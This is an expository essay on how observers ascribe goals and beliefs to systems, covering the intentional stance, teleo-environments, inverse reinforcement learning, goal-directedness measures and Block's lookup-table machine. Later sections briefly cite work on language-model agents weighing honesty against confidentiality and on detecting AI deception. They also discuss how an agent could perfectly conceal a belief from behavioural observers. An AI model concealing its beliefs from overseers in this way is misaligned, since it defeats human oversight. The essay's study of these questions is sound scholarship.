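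Dennett held that any system is a believer if the intentional stance yields many reliable predictions of its behaviour. Observers can choose whether to adopt the stance, but whether it works is an objective fact. He did not count the lectern in his lecture hall as a believer. One could describe it as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, but this adds no predictive power, because everyone already knew the lectern would stay put.

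Dennett was willing to say that a thermostat turns off the boiler when it comes to believe that the room is warm enough, but he thought this belief had very little content. The same mechanism, connected to other devices, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so at most it believes that some unspecified thing is too much one way or the other. Suppose engineers then let it see whether people are shivering, teach it some geography, and have it buy its own fuel. Each addition reduces the number of other jobs the system could do without internal changes. Eventually we can't imagine it working anywhere else, and we say that it has beliefs about heat and about this room.

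Dennett accepted that two interpretations of one system could still be equally good, in which case there is no further fact about which is correct. Like McCarthy, he thought this hardly ever mattered for people.

### Teleo-environments

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) developed a mathematical version of the stance in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* and gave the proofs in a companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025). Their observer knows the system's policy π but nothing about its inside. The policy gives the probability of each action after every possible sequence of sensor values and earlier actions. Once the system has performed an action a and sensed a value s, it follows a new policy, π′, from then on.

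The observer then imagines an environment ε that receives the system's actions and returns sensor values. At each step, ε also produces a signal, either "success" or "nothing", which the agent never senses. McGregor and colleagues call ε a *teleo-environment*. The agent's goal is to make success occur at least once. Let S(π, ε) be the probability that policy π achieves this in ε. The observer may ascribe ε to the system if π is *optimal* for ε, meaning that no policy has a higher S in ε.

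A teleo-environment therefore combines a goal with a belief about how the world responds. It need not resemble the system's real surroundings. Suppose the man walks south, away from a well to the north. His policy could be optimal for an imagined country where the well is to the south and drinking counts as success. It could also be optimal for one where the well is to the north and success means getting away from it, so both ascriptions are permissible.

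The heater's goal is to keep the temperature within a permitted range, which is not an event that happens once. We can still express it as one by imagining an inspector who visits once, at a random time that the heater can't detect. The heater succeeds if the temperature is in range during the visit. Since the inspector could come at any step, the heater can be certain of success only if it keeps the room in range throughout.

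In this framework, the agent and environment produce their outputs at the same moment, so each reading is one step old. The room therefore swings between 18 and 22 degrees, as it did in McCarthy and Hayes's notation. If that is the permitted range, and the room starts at 20 degrees with the heater off, the heater is certain to succeed and the ascription is permissible. An observer could equally ascribe a goal and a belief about a tank with a pump and a leak, because a policy contains only labels for actions and readings, which is an exact version of Dennett's point about the thermostat.

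### Updating on not having succeeded

McGregor and colleagues prove that if ε is permissible for π, the observer can revise it by Bayes' rule after each step and get a permissible ascription for π′. Otherwise the observer would have to start again after every step, and the ascription would be of little use. Surprisingly, the observer has to update not only on the action and the sensor value, but also on the assumption that success did *not* occur at that step. The agent has no access to whether success occurred, and the assumption may be false. McGregor and colleagues call the procedure *value-laden filtering*.

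In their example, the first step produces a success with probability 0.9 and leads to environment X. Otherwise, it leads to environment Y. The agent can't tell X from Y. Action A produces a success in X, and action B produces one in Y.

| Next action | In X (probability 0.9) | In Y (probability 0.1) | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | a second success | no success | 0.9 |
| B | the first success still counts | a first success | 1.0 |

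An agent that updated only on its sensor values would be 90% sure that it was in X. If it then tried to produce a success from that point on, it would choose A. But if it is in X, it has already succeeded, so its action makes a difference only in Y. It should therefore choose B, although X is nine times as likely. Similarly, a lost hiker who has sent a distress message should light a signal fire even if the message probably got through, because the fire matters only if the message didn't.

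The proof divides the chance of success at the first step:

S(π, ε) = P(success now) + Σ P(no success now, s, a) · S(π′, ε′),

where the sum covers every sensor value s and action a, and ε′ is ε revised on s, a and the lack of success. Later behaviour appears only in the terms where success has not yet occurred. Suppose that, after some particular s and a, another policy did better in ε′ than π′. A system could follow π until that point and then switch to the better policy, which would raise its overall chance of success. But π was optimal, so no better policy exists.

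It seems odd to say that the hiker is certain the message failed when the hiker would probably bet that it arrived. McGregor and colleagues offer another ascription, in which the environment stops producing successes after the first one. Ordinary Bayesian updating then works. In the example, the agent is still 90% sure that it is in X, but it can't succeed again there. A now has no chance of producing a success and B has a chance of 0.1, so the agent again chooses B. The same behaviour fits an agent that is sure it has not yet succeeded and one that thinks it probably has but doesn't care about repeating it, so the observer can again change the ascribed goal instead of the ascribed belief.

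The ascribed beliefs also depend on the agent's history, not on its internal state. As the room cools from 22 to 19 degrees, the heater's controller stays off and its future policy does not change, but the updated ascription gives the exact temperature at each step. All four ascriptions are permissible for the same policy, whereas a belief map would have to give the off state a single belief covering all four temperatures.

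### Which policies a goal and belief can specify

Permissibility is a weak requirement. If success never occurs in the imagined environment, every policy has zero chance of success, so every policy is optimal. Any system therefore has at least one permissible ascription. McGregor and colleagues also consider a stronger relation. A teleo-environment *specifies* a policy if that policy is the only optimal one, so anyone who knew the belief and the goal could work out everything the system would do. They prove that some teleo-environment specifies a policy if and only if the policy is deterministic.

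One half of the proof shows that a random policy can't be the only optimal one. A random policy is a mixture of other policies. For example, a heater that tosses a coin for its first action is an equal mixture of one that starts by heating and one that starts by idling. The mixture's chance of success is the average of theirs, so at least one of them does at least as well as the mixture.

For the other half, McGregor and colleagues construct a test for any given deterministic policy π. As long as the agent acts exactly as π would, the test environment returns a random sensor value at each step and produces a success with probability 3/4. After the first departure from π, it never produces a success again. A system that follows π has a (1/4)<sup>n</sup> chance of going n steps without a success, so it is certain to succeed eventually. Any other policy might depart from π before its first success,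 and then it fails.

Suppose a second heater differs from the first only in its action after a low reading followed directly by a high one. There are three possible readings, so the chance of getting a particular reading without a success is 1/12 at each step. The second heater fails if it gets those two readings without a success and then has no success at the step where it departs from π, which has probability 1/12 × 1/12 × 1/4, or 1/576. The test therefore distinguishes two heaters that would behave identically in a real room, where a low reading never comes directly before a high one.

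A teleo-environment can specify a policy only if every sensor value is possible at every step. If a value were impossible, the agent could respond to it in any way without affecting its chance of success. The ordinary room allows only one reading at each step, so a goal such as keeping the room at a certain temperature can make the heater's policy optimal, but no goal there can make it the only optimal policy.

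An observer can't identify agents by testing whether their behaviour is optimal, because every deterministic system is uniquely optimal for some combination of goal and belief. In the proof, the system "believes" that it can succeed only by doing exactly what it does. McGregor and colleagues doubt that anyone would find this a helpful explanation of a real agent, but their framework doesn't yet rank permissible ascriptions.

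### The absent-minded driver

Real agents have limited memories, so an agent may be the best of its kind without being the best possible. McGregor and colleagues therefore also consider an observer who compares a policy only with others in a restricted class. Under this restriction, their result about updating sometimes fails, as they show with a version of the *absent-minded driver*, a well-known problem in decision theory.

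A motorway has infinitely many identical exits, and a driver wants to take the second. The driver has no memory, so can't tell whether any exits have gone by, and can choose only the probability p of turning at each exit. To succeed, the driver must pass the first exit and turn at the second, which has probability (1 − p)p. This is highest when p is one half, where it equals one quarter. Tossing a fair coin at every exit is therefore the only optimal policy without memory. The two deterministic policies without memory always fail, because a driver who always turns takes the first exit and one who never turns takes none.

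After the driver passes the first exit, the updated ascription is that the next exit is the right one. For that problem, a driver without memory who turned 90% of the time would succeed 90% of the time, but this driver still tosses a coin and succeeds half the time. The driver is no longer the best of the class, so the updated ascription isn't permissible. The observer can ascribe the original problem again at every exit, but then the driver's beliefs never take account of the exits already passed.

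The proof fails here because it relies on switching from one policy to another. The switch would be to continue at the first exit and turn at the next, which requires memory. If the class contains every policy that such a switch can produce, updating works.

The failure can occur even when the agent's policy is deterministic. In another example, an agent with n memory states must first perform a special action and afterwards repeat whichever of n signals it has just received. It needs one state for the special action, so it can't repeat all the signals. It still reserves that state after the first step, when it no longer needs the special action, so the updated ascription isn't permissible.

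### Beliefs, preferences and a decision criterion

Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz formalised McCarthy's and Newell's ideas differently. In *Modeling agents as qualitative decision makers* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 1997), they describe an agent by its beliefs, preferences and decision strategy, which together determine what it does. The strategy is ascribed separately because an agent that is unsure of its situation needs a way to compare actions with several possible outcomes. One such strategy is *maximin*, which chooses the action whose worst possible outcome is best.

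A description of this type accounts well for the heater's cycle with the original timing. Suppose the heater has the beliefs from its belief map and prefers temperatures closer to 20.

| State and belief | If it heats | Worst distance from 20 | If it idles | Worst distance from 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on: 19 or 20 | 20 or 21 | 1 | 18 or 19 | 2 |
| off: 20 or 21 | 21 or 22 | 2 | 19 or 20 | 1 |

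Under maximin, the heater heats when it is on and idles when it is off, so the description gives the right action at all four steps. The goal never changes and the beliefs are always true. The three descriptions tested against McCarthy's conditions each lacked one of these advantages. This description has them all because it allows the heater to be unsure of the temperature.

The additional part also gives the observer another way to explain the same behaviour. An optimist, who chooses the action whose best possible outcome is best, would act the same way as the maximin heater in both states. Similarly, someone who carries an umbrella on a cloudy day may be cautious and think it might rain, or an optimist who is certain it will.

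But maximin can't account for all behaviour. In *On the Foundations of Qualitative Decision Theory*, Brafman and Tennenholtz (1996) asked which behaviours a given decision procedure could produce, and found two conditions that an agent's choices meet exactly when maximin could produce them. They were following Leonard Savage, who had identified conditions under which an observer can model someone's choices as maximising expected utility, the average value of the outcomes weighted by probability.

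Behaviour can rule maximin out. Suppose an agent prefers to take an umbrella when it knows it will rain and when it knows it will be dry, but prefers to leave the umbrella at home when it doesn't know which. The first two preferences imply that the worst outcome with the umbrella is better than the worst outcome without it, so maximin can't produce the third. An observer who proposes maximin therefore risks being wrong, unlike one who proposes only that the agent is optimal for some teleo-environment.

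### Inferring rewards from behaviour

Researchers in machine learning face the same problem when they want a program to work out a person's goals. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, the program observes the person's behaviour and infers a *reward function*, which gives a number to each action in each situation. The program usually has a description of the environment, and its designers generally assume that the person acts optimally, apart from random errors. If the person makes the same mistake repeatedly, the program can therefore misread the mistake as a preference. For example, it could infer that someone who always forgets her umbrella enjoys getting wet.

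Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens without the assumption. They describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns any reward function into a policy and includes the person's rationality and biases. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the person's policy π if p(R) = π. They give the program a full description of the environment and the policy, so it can already predict everything the person will do.

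Even then, every reward function remains possible. For any R, there is a planner that ignores rewards and always produces π, so this planner and R are compatible with π. Three especially simple pairs also fit any policy:

- a planner that always produces π, with a reward of zero for everything;
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else;
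- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the negatives of those rewards.

A preference for simple explanations does not rule out such pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any compatible pair is enough to compute π, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than π. The three pairs above need only π and a few more instructions, so they are about as simple as a compatible pair can be. A pair that captured a person's real wants and biases would probably be more complex.

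The sensible pair also has an opposite of nearly the same length. If (p, R) fits the behaviour, so does a pair with the reward function −R and a planner that reverses the sign of any reward before applying p. The man who walks away from the well may dislike water and be good at avoiding it, or he may want water and be systematically bad at getting it.

Part of this argument is only semi-formal, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. One could invent a language in which the sensible pair had a one-character name. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that reasonable languages can express operations such as reversing a sign in a short program. This is plausible, but nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

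Their result differs from a better-known ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning. If a person acts optimally, several reward functions may explain what she does in one environment, but watching her in enough different environments can narrow them down to those that rank everything the same way. If we don't know how rational she is, more environments need not help, because we can choose a new planner that fits whatever she does in them.

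McGregor and colleagues rule out the reversed planner by requiring the agent to be optimal, at least within a class, but they let the observer vary the beliefs as freely as the goals. Inverse reinforcement learning usually holds the environment fixed instead. If the observer assumes nothing about goals, beliefs or optimality, the man at the well may be uninterested, ignorant or perverse.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions", their term for assumptions about the person's rewards or planner that can't come from observation alone. They note that people often agree about when somebody is acting irrationally, so people must already share some of these assumptions. The heater's owner relies on one too. When the heater is still running at 30 degrees, she says it thinks the room is cold, because she assumes nobody would have built it to want 40 degrees.

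## Testing whether an ascription says anything

Every deterministic policy is the single best policy for some goal and belief. So finding a goal and belief that perfectly fit the behaviour of a stone, a broken heater or a chess champion is no evidence that it is an agent. An observer who says that a heater wants the room to be at 20 degrees needs a further reason to prefer this to describing how its switch works, or to the trivial claim that the heater wants to do exactly what it does.

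### Comparing agents with devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, proposed describing a system in both ways and seeing which description predicts its actions better. A *device* in their sense is a rule that turns inputs into outputs, while an *agent* usually takes the best action for some goal. The observer lists the possible devices and the possible agents, and gives each a starting probability. Let D be the average probability that the devices gave to the actions the system took, and A the average for the agents. If the observer has no initial preference between the lists, Bayes' rule gives

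P(agent | actions) = A / (A + D).

Averaging prevents trivial interpretations from scoring best. A list with a separate goal for every possible behaviour spreads its probability over all those behaviours, so it gives very little to the one that occurs.

The heater can illustrate the calculation, using an invented list of devices and another of agents. Each device chooses its action from the latest reading and its own last action. These have six combinations, which gives 2<sup>6</sup> = 64 possible devices. Each agent tries to keep the room as close as possible to one of the 16 temperatures from 15 to 30 degrees, and picks at random when two actions are equally good. Within each list, all entries are equally likely at the start.

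The four-step cycle contains four of the six combinations. One device in 16 gets all four right, and it gets every later cycle right too, so D stays at 1/16. Only the agent with the goal of 20 degrees remains possible after the first cycle. It predicts the heater's actions at 19 and 21 degrees, but at 20 it gives each action a probability of one half. The room is at 20 twice per cycle, so A shrinks by a factor of four each cycle.

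| Cycles observed | D | A | Probability that the heater is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/16 | 1/64 | 20% |
| 2 | 1/16 | 1/256 | 6% |
| 3 | 1/16 | 1/1,024 | 1.5% |

The result changes if the agents are cautious and have the beliefs from the heater's belief map. The goal of 20 degrees then predicts all four actions, A remains 1/16, and the probability stays at 50% however long the observer watches. If the observer had considered only eight temperatures, the probability would be 67%. Orseau and colleagues also put the thermostat "on the knife edge", because its two descriptions are about equally simple.

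The experiments used a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The devices respond to the cell in front and the last move. The agents head for one of the balloons, with occasional errors. The table gives minus the natural logarithm of the probability of each path, so a lower number means a better prediction.

| Path | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Circling for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
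| Turning at every wall | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Going straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Taking 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Heading for one balloon, then for another | 64.49 | 30.30 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

The straight path favours the agent by about 940 to 1. For the triangle following the walls, a short rule about turning predicts the path much better than saying that it "wants to avoid walls", as an onlooker might. For the path that changes direction, the result depends on whether the agents can change goals. If they can't, their figure is 92.14, and the triangle counts as a device.

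An ascription can pass this test even if the system doesn't plan. The network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo only reacts to the board, but "it wants to win at Go" is far shorter than a mechanical description of the network, which is an enormous list of numbers.

However, the result depends on the lists, and very general lists make the difficulty worse. A list of all possible programs includes programs that work out what an agent would do, so the devices can never score much worse than the agents. If the observer penalises slow programs but not the time agents spend calculating, nearly everything may look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggested correcting this by, for example, doubling the penalty for the length of a goal, but they gave no independent reason for that figure.

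A simpler version of the test is to infer a goal from the first half of a run and use it to predict the second half. *Trilemma* (2026), a study of how language-model agents choose between honesty, confidentiality and finishing a task, uses this test to defend its use of intentional terms. It reports that these forecasts usually work far better than forecasts made without a goal. Because the second half could have contradicted the inferred goal, a successful forecast is better evidence for that goal than a fit to the whole run. But to show that the goal is the best explanation, the forecast would also have to beat a good mechanical one.

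In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) offer a counterexample to any test of this kind. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe reduces the flow as much as possible, so a test that looks only at what a system actually does may class the rock as an agent. They add that the description of a system with a single two-way choice is already so short that ascribing a goal to the system can't shorten it.

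### Measuring how goal-directed a system is

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replaced the choice between agent and device with a score. They ask how much better than chance an observer can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a given goal. Since agents can be more or less competent, they consider every level of success that is possible. For each level, they take the policy that reaches it while being otherwise as random as possible. The observer then uses whichever of these policies, π*, predicts the system best. For a system that makes one decision among n actions, the score is

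MEG = average of [log π*(action) − log(1/n)],

where MEG stands for "maximum entropy goal-directedness". For several decisions, the observer adds up the terms.

Suppose a mouse goes towards a piece of cheese 80% of the time and away from it otherwise. The best model assigns the same probabilities, so its average log probability is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing at random gives log ½ = −0.69. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum. So does a mouse that always runs away from it, because that behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues note, though, that one could make the second mouse's score negative. The score is always zero for a goal that the system can't affect.

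If we treat each step of the heater's cycle as a separate decision, the goal of 20 degrees again predicts only two of the four actions, so the average score is about 0.35, half the maximum. But if the goal can be about the heater's own actions, the goal "heat when the switch is on and idle when it is off" scores the full 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for some goal about its own actions. They avoid this trivial result by having the observer choose what the goal is about, such as the room's temperature, and exclude the actions.

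Researchers tested the measure in a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent has to get from the top left corner to the top right without falling off a cliff along the top edge, while wind sometimes blows it a square too far upwards. As they made the agent's policy more random, its score fell towards zero. When they enlarged the target from one square to as many as four, the score for reaching the target fell, because more policies now succeeded by luck. The score stayed high when the program could choose the goal that fitted best, because the best policy goes to the nearest target squares and the agent looks as if it wants only those.

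Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, consider this kind of ambiguity a general problem. The mouse may want cheese, this particular piece of cheese, or an end to its hunger. The heater's goal is ambiguous in the same way, since it also scores 0.35 if the goal is any temperature from 19 to 21. They also imagine a maze without cheese, where a mouse searching hard and a mouse wandering about both score zero. MacDermott and colleagues can reply that a low score means there is little evidence of a goal, not that there is no goal. That is reasonable, but it means the score measures what a chosen set of variables reveals about the mouse. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that it measures only how well a formal model fits a system.

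Later work has aimed to separate trying to reach a goal from reaching it. Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, first measure what an agent can do, and then compare its performance on a larger task with the best it could have done with those abilities. A score of 1 means it made full use of them, and 0 means it did no better than chance. For example, if acting at random earns 2 points and full use of its abilities would earn 10, an agent that earns 6 scores 0.5. By this standard, a heater with a weak element could be fully goal-directed even if it never got the room above 17 degrees in winter.

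*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) goes further by changing the environment in controlled ways, to test whether the agent still appears to pursue its goal, and by examining the agent's internal representations. MacDermott and colleagues had recognised that both were needed. Their score covers only the situations a system usually meets, so two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if a different first move takes them to different parts of the environment.

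### Changing what the actions do

Kenton and colleagues define agents, roughly, as systems that would adopt a different policy if their actions affected the world differently. The rock in the pipe doesn't meet this definition, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

In their example, a mouse stands on the middle one of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, and ice makes the mouse slip the wrong way with probability 0.25, so the mouse does best to go right. If the experimenter makes the ice slippery enough to raise the probability of slipping to 0.75, the mouse does best to go left. If the mouse switches to going left once it has had time to learn about the ice, it was going right because of where that would take it.

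The full procedure treats the rule behind each variable as something the experimenter can change. The experimenter changes one rule, such as how slippery the ice is, holds the others fixed, and checks whether the mouse's policy changes. Two further checks involve cutting connections:

- If the mouse's choice no longer affects anything, its policy should stop responding to such changes. Otherwise it was not responding for the sake of the results.
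- If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, and the mouse then stops responding to the ice, its position mattered only as a means.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure correctly identifies decisions and goals under certain assumptions, including that every agent always acts optimally.

To apply the test to the heater, suppose somebody replaces the heating element with a cooling unit in hot weather. The room now cools by 1 degree when the unit runs and warms by 1 degree when it idles. Starting from (on, 19), the controller runs the unit, reads low at 18, stays on, and keeps cooling the room. The heater doesn't adapt, so it is not an agent. But its designers would have wired the controller the other way round if they had known about the cooling unit, so the heater together with the process that created it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues conclude the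 same about thermostats, and about most programs that learn from rewards and then stop learning. They consider it an insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them.

The result is less clear if an engineer adds a rule that the controller permanently swaps "run" and "idle" after ten low readings in a row while the unit is running. The new controller recovers from the change to a cooling unit, so it seems to pass, but its policy hasn't changed because it already included the swap. Kenton and colleagues can tell a change of policy from a fixed policy's response in the mouse's case, because the mouse runs the same maze many times and learns only between runs. A heater that runs continuously has no such breaks, so the observer has to decide which changes count as a new policy. MacDermott and colleagues similarly object that somebody has to label by hand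 which variables are rules.

The procedure also miscounts agents that share a goal. If a person and a robot both act for the person's benefit, it counts them as one agent.

### Verdicts that depend on the observer

In each of these tests, the observer makes choices that affect the outcome. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that this is unavoidable. They take four conditions for agency from earlier work and argue that each one requires a choice:

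- **A boundary.** If a person feels the way with a stick, the stick may be part of the agent or part of its surroundings.
- **Being the source of its actions.** A wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it isn't the source of its fall, but whether a system counts as a source depends on which causes the observer includes.
- **A goal.** A thermostat stuck on 20 degrees can count as having the goal of setting the temperature to 20, and a rock as having the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. The observer needs a principle for dismissing such goals as meaningless.
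- **Adaptation.** A fixed rule gives different outputs for different inputs, but the rule itself never changes. The observer has to decide which kind of change matters.

Abel and colleagues call a set of these choices a *reference frame*. Their argument suggests also testing an ascription by varying the choices and seeing whether it still holds. The ascription of agency to the heater fails this test, because under Kenton and colleagues' definition, whether the heater is an agent depends on whether the boundary includes its designers.

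But Abel and colleagues go too far in calling the choices arbitrary. One can divide the heater's cycle into a clock and a switch, but that division fails when somebody opens a window. A choice that fails under such a change is worse than one that doesn't. In physics, an object's speed also depends on the frame of reference, but exact rules convert speeds between frames. Abel and colleagues have no such rules yet. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a precise definition of frames and the choice between them for later.

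### What methods of inference take for granted

Many methods for inferring goals and beliefs assume that the system has some. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) trains a program to infer a simulated agent's desire, belief and goal from the first part of its path. The simulator supplies the right answers during training, the goals and beliefs come from fixed lists, and the agents follow nearly the shortest path. The paper acknowledges that if behaviour doesn't have this structure, there are no well-defined answers. The program's success therefore can't show that an unfamiliar system has a goal.

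Even when the system does have a goal, more data may not identify it. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes a family of reward functions that produce the same behaviour. We can turn any reward function into another in its family by adding an amount that depends on the agent's current situation and subtracting the discounted amount expected for its next situation. Over time the additions and subtractions cancel, except for the first addition, which the agent's actions can't affect, so the agent has no reason to act differently.

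Researchers can sometimes infer an agent's beliefs by assuming they know its goal. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a study of professional tennis players that assumes the server wants to win. The researchers could then infer from each player's serves how that player believed serve direction affected the chance of winning. The paper also warns that a wrong assumption can fit the observed behaviour perfectly and still give wrong predictions when the environment changes. A change in the environment is therefore a good test of an ascription, as it was for the mouse on the ice.

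### A machine that looks up every answer

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues that behaviour alone is not enough to establish agency, partly because the best poker player may lose through bad luck. Bad luck is a good reason not to judge a player by one game, but a policy covers every hand the player might hold.

The philosopher Ned Block raised a more serious objection in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He argued that two systems could behave identically in every actual and possible circumstance, yet only one might be intelligent because they process information differently. Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up each reply in a gigantic table of sensible answers. *Can AI and humans genuinely communicate?* (2024) adapts the example to a robot that imitates a woman called Val, using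 a table of how she would respond to any sounds she might hear. The robot could even pass a test of whether it understands that another person has a false belief, because the table includes Val's answers to the test.

The objection applies equally to goals. A heater could look up its action in a table of all possible sequences of readings, up to some length, and behave exactly like the two-state controller for that long. Orseau and colleagues' comparison and MacDermott and colleagues' score would each give the same result for the table as for the controller.

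One reply is that nobody could build the conversation machine. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, points out that the table grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) calculates that a table for 100-word conversations with a 10,000-word vocabulary would need 10<sup>400</sup> entries. The paper measures a system's "intelligence density" by dividing the logarithm of the number of cases it handles by the number of bits it stores, so the table's density is practically zero.

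Fluent speech is therefore excellent evidence that a speaker isn't using such a table. But Block's claim was about what intelligence is, which doesn't depend on how likely we are to meet such a machine. The density calculation also counts what the machine stores, which is a fact about its internals, so it supports Block more than it refutes him.

*Behaviorism and psychologism* replies that Block's machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. To succeed, this reply has to find a fault in answers that an intelligent person could also have given. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines machine intelligence by performance, and concedes that Block's challenge applies to its measure and to any other test that relies only on external behaviour.

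Kenton and colleagues' point about creation suggests a different answer. If the world had worked differently, Val would have answered differently, and the robot's makers would have filled in the table differently. So the robot and its makers together pass the test of adaptation, but the robot with its finished table does not. This matches the intuition that the intelligence is Val's and the makers'. An observer can reach this answer without opening the robot, but must know how the robot came to exist, which its future behaviour will not reveal.

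### What a state means and what it causes

The philosopher Fred Dretske, whose work on the origins of agency Abel and colleagues cite, argued instead that a system acts on a belief only if the belief's *content*, meaning what it is about, helps to explain what the belief causes. A soprano singing a word may shatter a glass with a high note, but the word's meaning does not help to explain why the glass breaks. Similarly, the bend in the thermostat's metal strip carries the information that the room is cold, but the same bend would close the switch whatever caused it.

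*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) similarly objects that predicting behaviour with the intentional stance is different from finding what causes that behaviour.

According to Dretske, the content of the thermostat's state explains why the *designer* connected the strip to the switch. In an animal that learns, the content of an internal state can explain the animal's own behaviour. For example, a bird that gets sick after eating a certain butterfly may learn to avoid butterflies that look like it. The sight of one then makes the bird turn away because of what that sight indicated in the past.

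An experimenter can test some of this through behaviour by reversing what a signal indicates during training, so that the patterned butterflies are harmless and the plain ones make the bird sick. If the bird then learns to avoid the plain ones, what the signal indicated affected what it learned. This test is close to Kenton and colleagues', but it changes what the agent's inputs mean instead of what its actions do. It must be done while the bird is learning. If an exact copy of the trained bird came about by chance, it would avoid the same butterflies and learn equally well from then on. But by Dretske's standard, its first avoidance would not be due to what the pattern had indicated, because the copy has no past.

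This difference doesn't affect any prediction, so someone who ascribes beliefs to predict behaviour can reasonably ignore it, but someone who wants to know why the bird behaves as it does can't. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) takes a position between the two. It holds that if we can't explain a system well without the intentional stance, this is evidence that the system is an agent, but isn't what makes it one. On this view, we have good evidence that the conversation machine is an agent, even though it isn't one.

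### Beliefs that behaviour cannot tell apart

Some beliefs differ even though they seem to lead to the same actions. Suppose one astronaut believes she is flying to the Evening Star and another believes she is flying to Venus. These are the same planet, so both steer the same course. An observer who knows their whole policies can still tell them apart, because a policy includes how an agent would answer questions that nobody actually asks. If asked whether she was flying to Venus, the first astronaut might say no.

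This reply works well for agents that can talk, but it can't settle whether the heater's low reading is about the room or about the metal strip. Warming the strip with a candle doesn't help, because the heater switches off on either interpretation.

Someone who can talk can also hide a belief completely. Suppose one of two neighbours saw where a box was buried and has resolved never to reveal or use the fact, while the other saw nothing. If the first keeps the resolution in every possible circumstance, the two have the same policy. Real people are probably never so consistent, and a defender of behaviour-based accounts can reply that bribes, threats or a careless word would probably expose the difference eventually. But this doesn't show that perfect concealment is impossible, and the first neighbour would still know where the box was buried when the second doesn't.

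Dennett gives the other reply, which is that there isn't always a further fact to find. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) allows for this too when similar ascriptions of belief give identical predictions. This is plausible for small differences in content, such as whether a dog believes that there is food on the table or that there is sausage on it, but much less plausible in the case of the neighbours.

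Evidence from inside a system might settle such cases, but it can also be hard to interpret. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained another program to tell from a network's internal numbers which task it had learned. That program did no better than chance. The networks only sorted points into classes, so the result is little evidence about agents that pursue goals over time, but it illustrates that systems can do the same job with very different insides. *Trilemma* examined the reasoning that its language-model agents wrote out before acting. This reasoning helped to predict and understand what the agents did, but it fluctuated so much that the researchers often found it hard to say whether an agent held a particular belief at a given moment.
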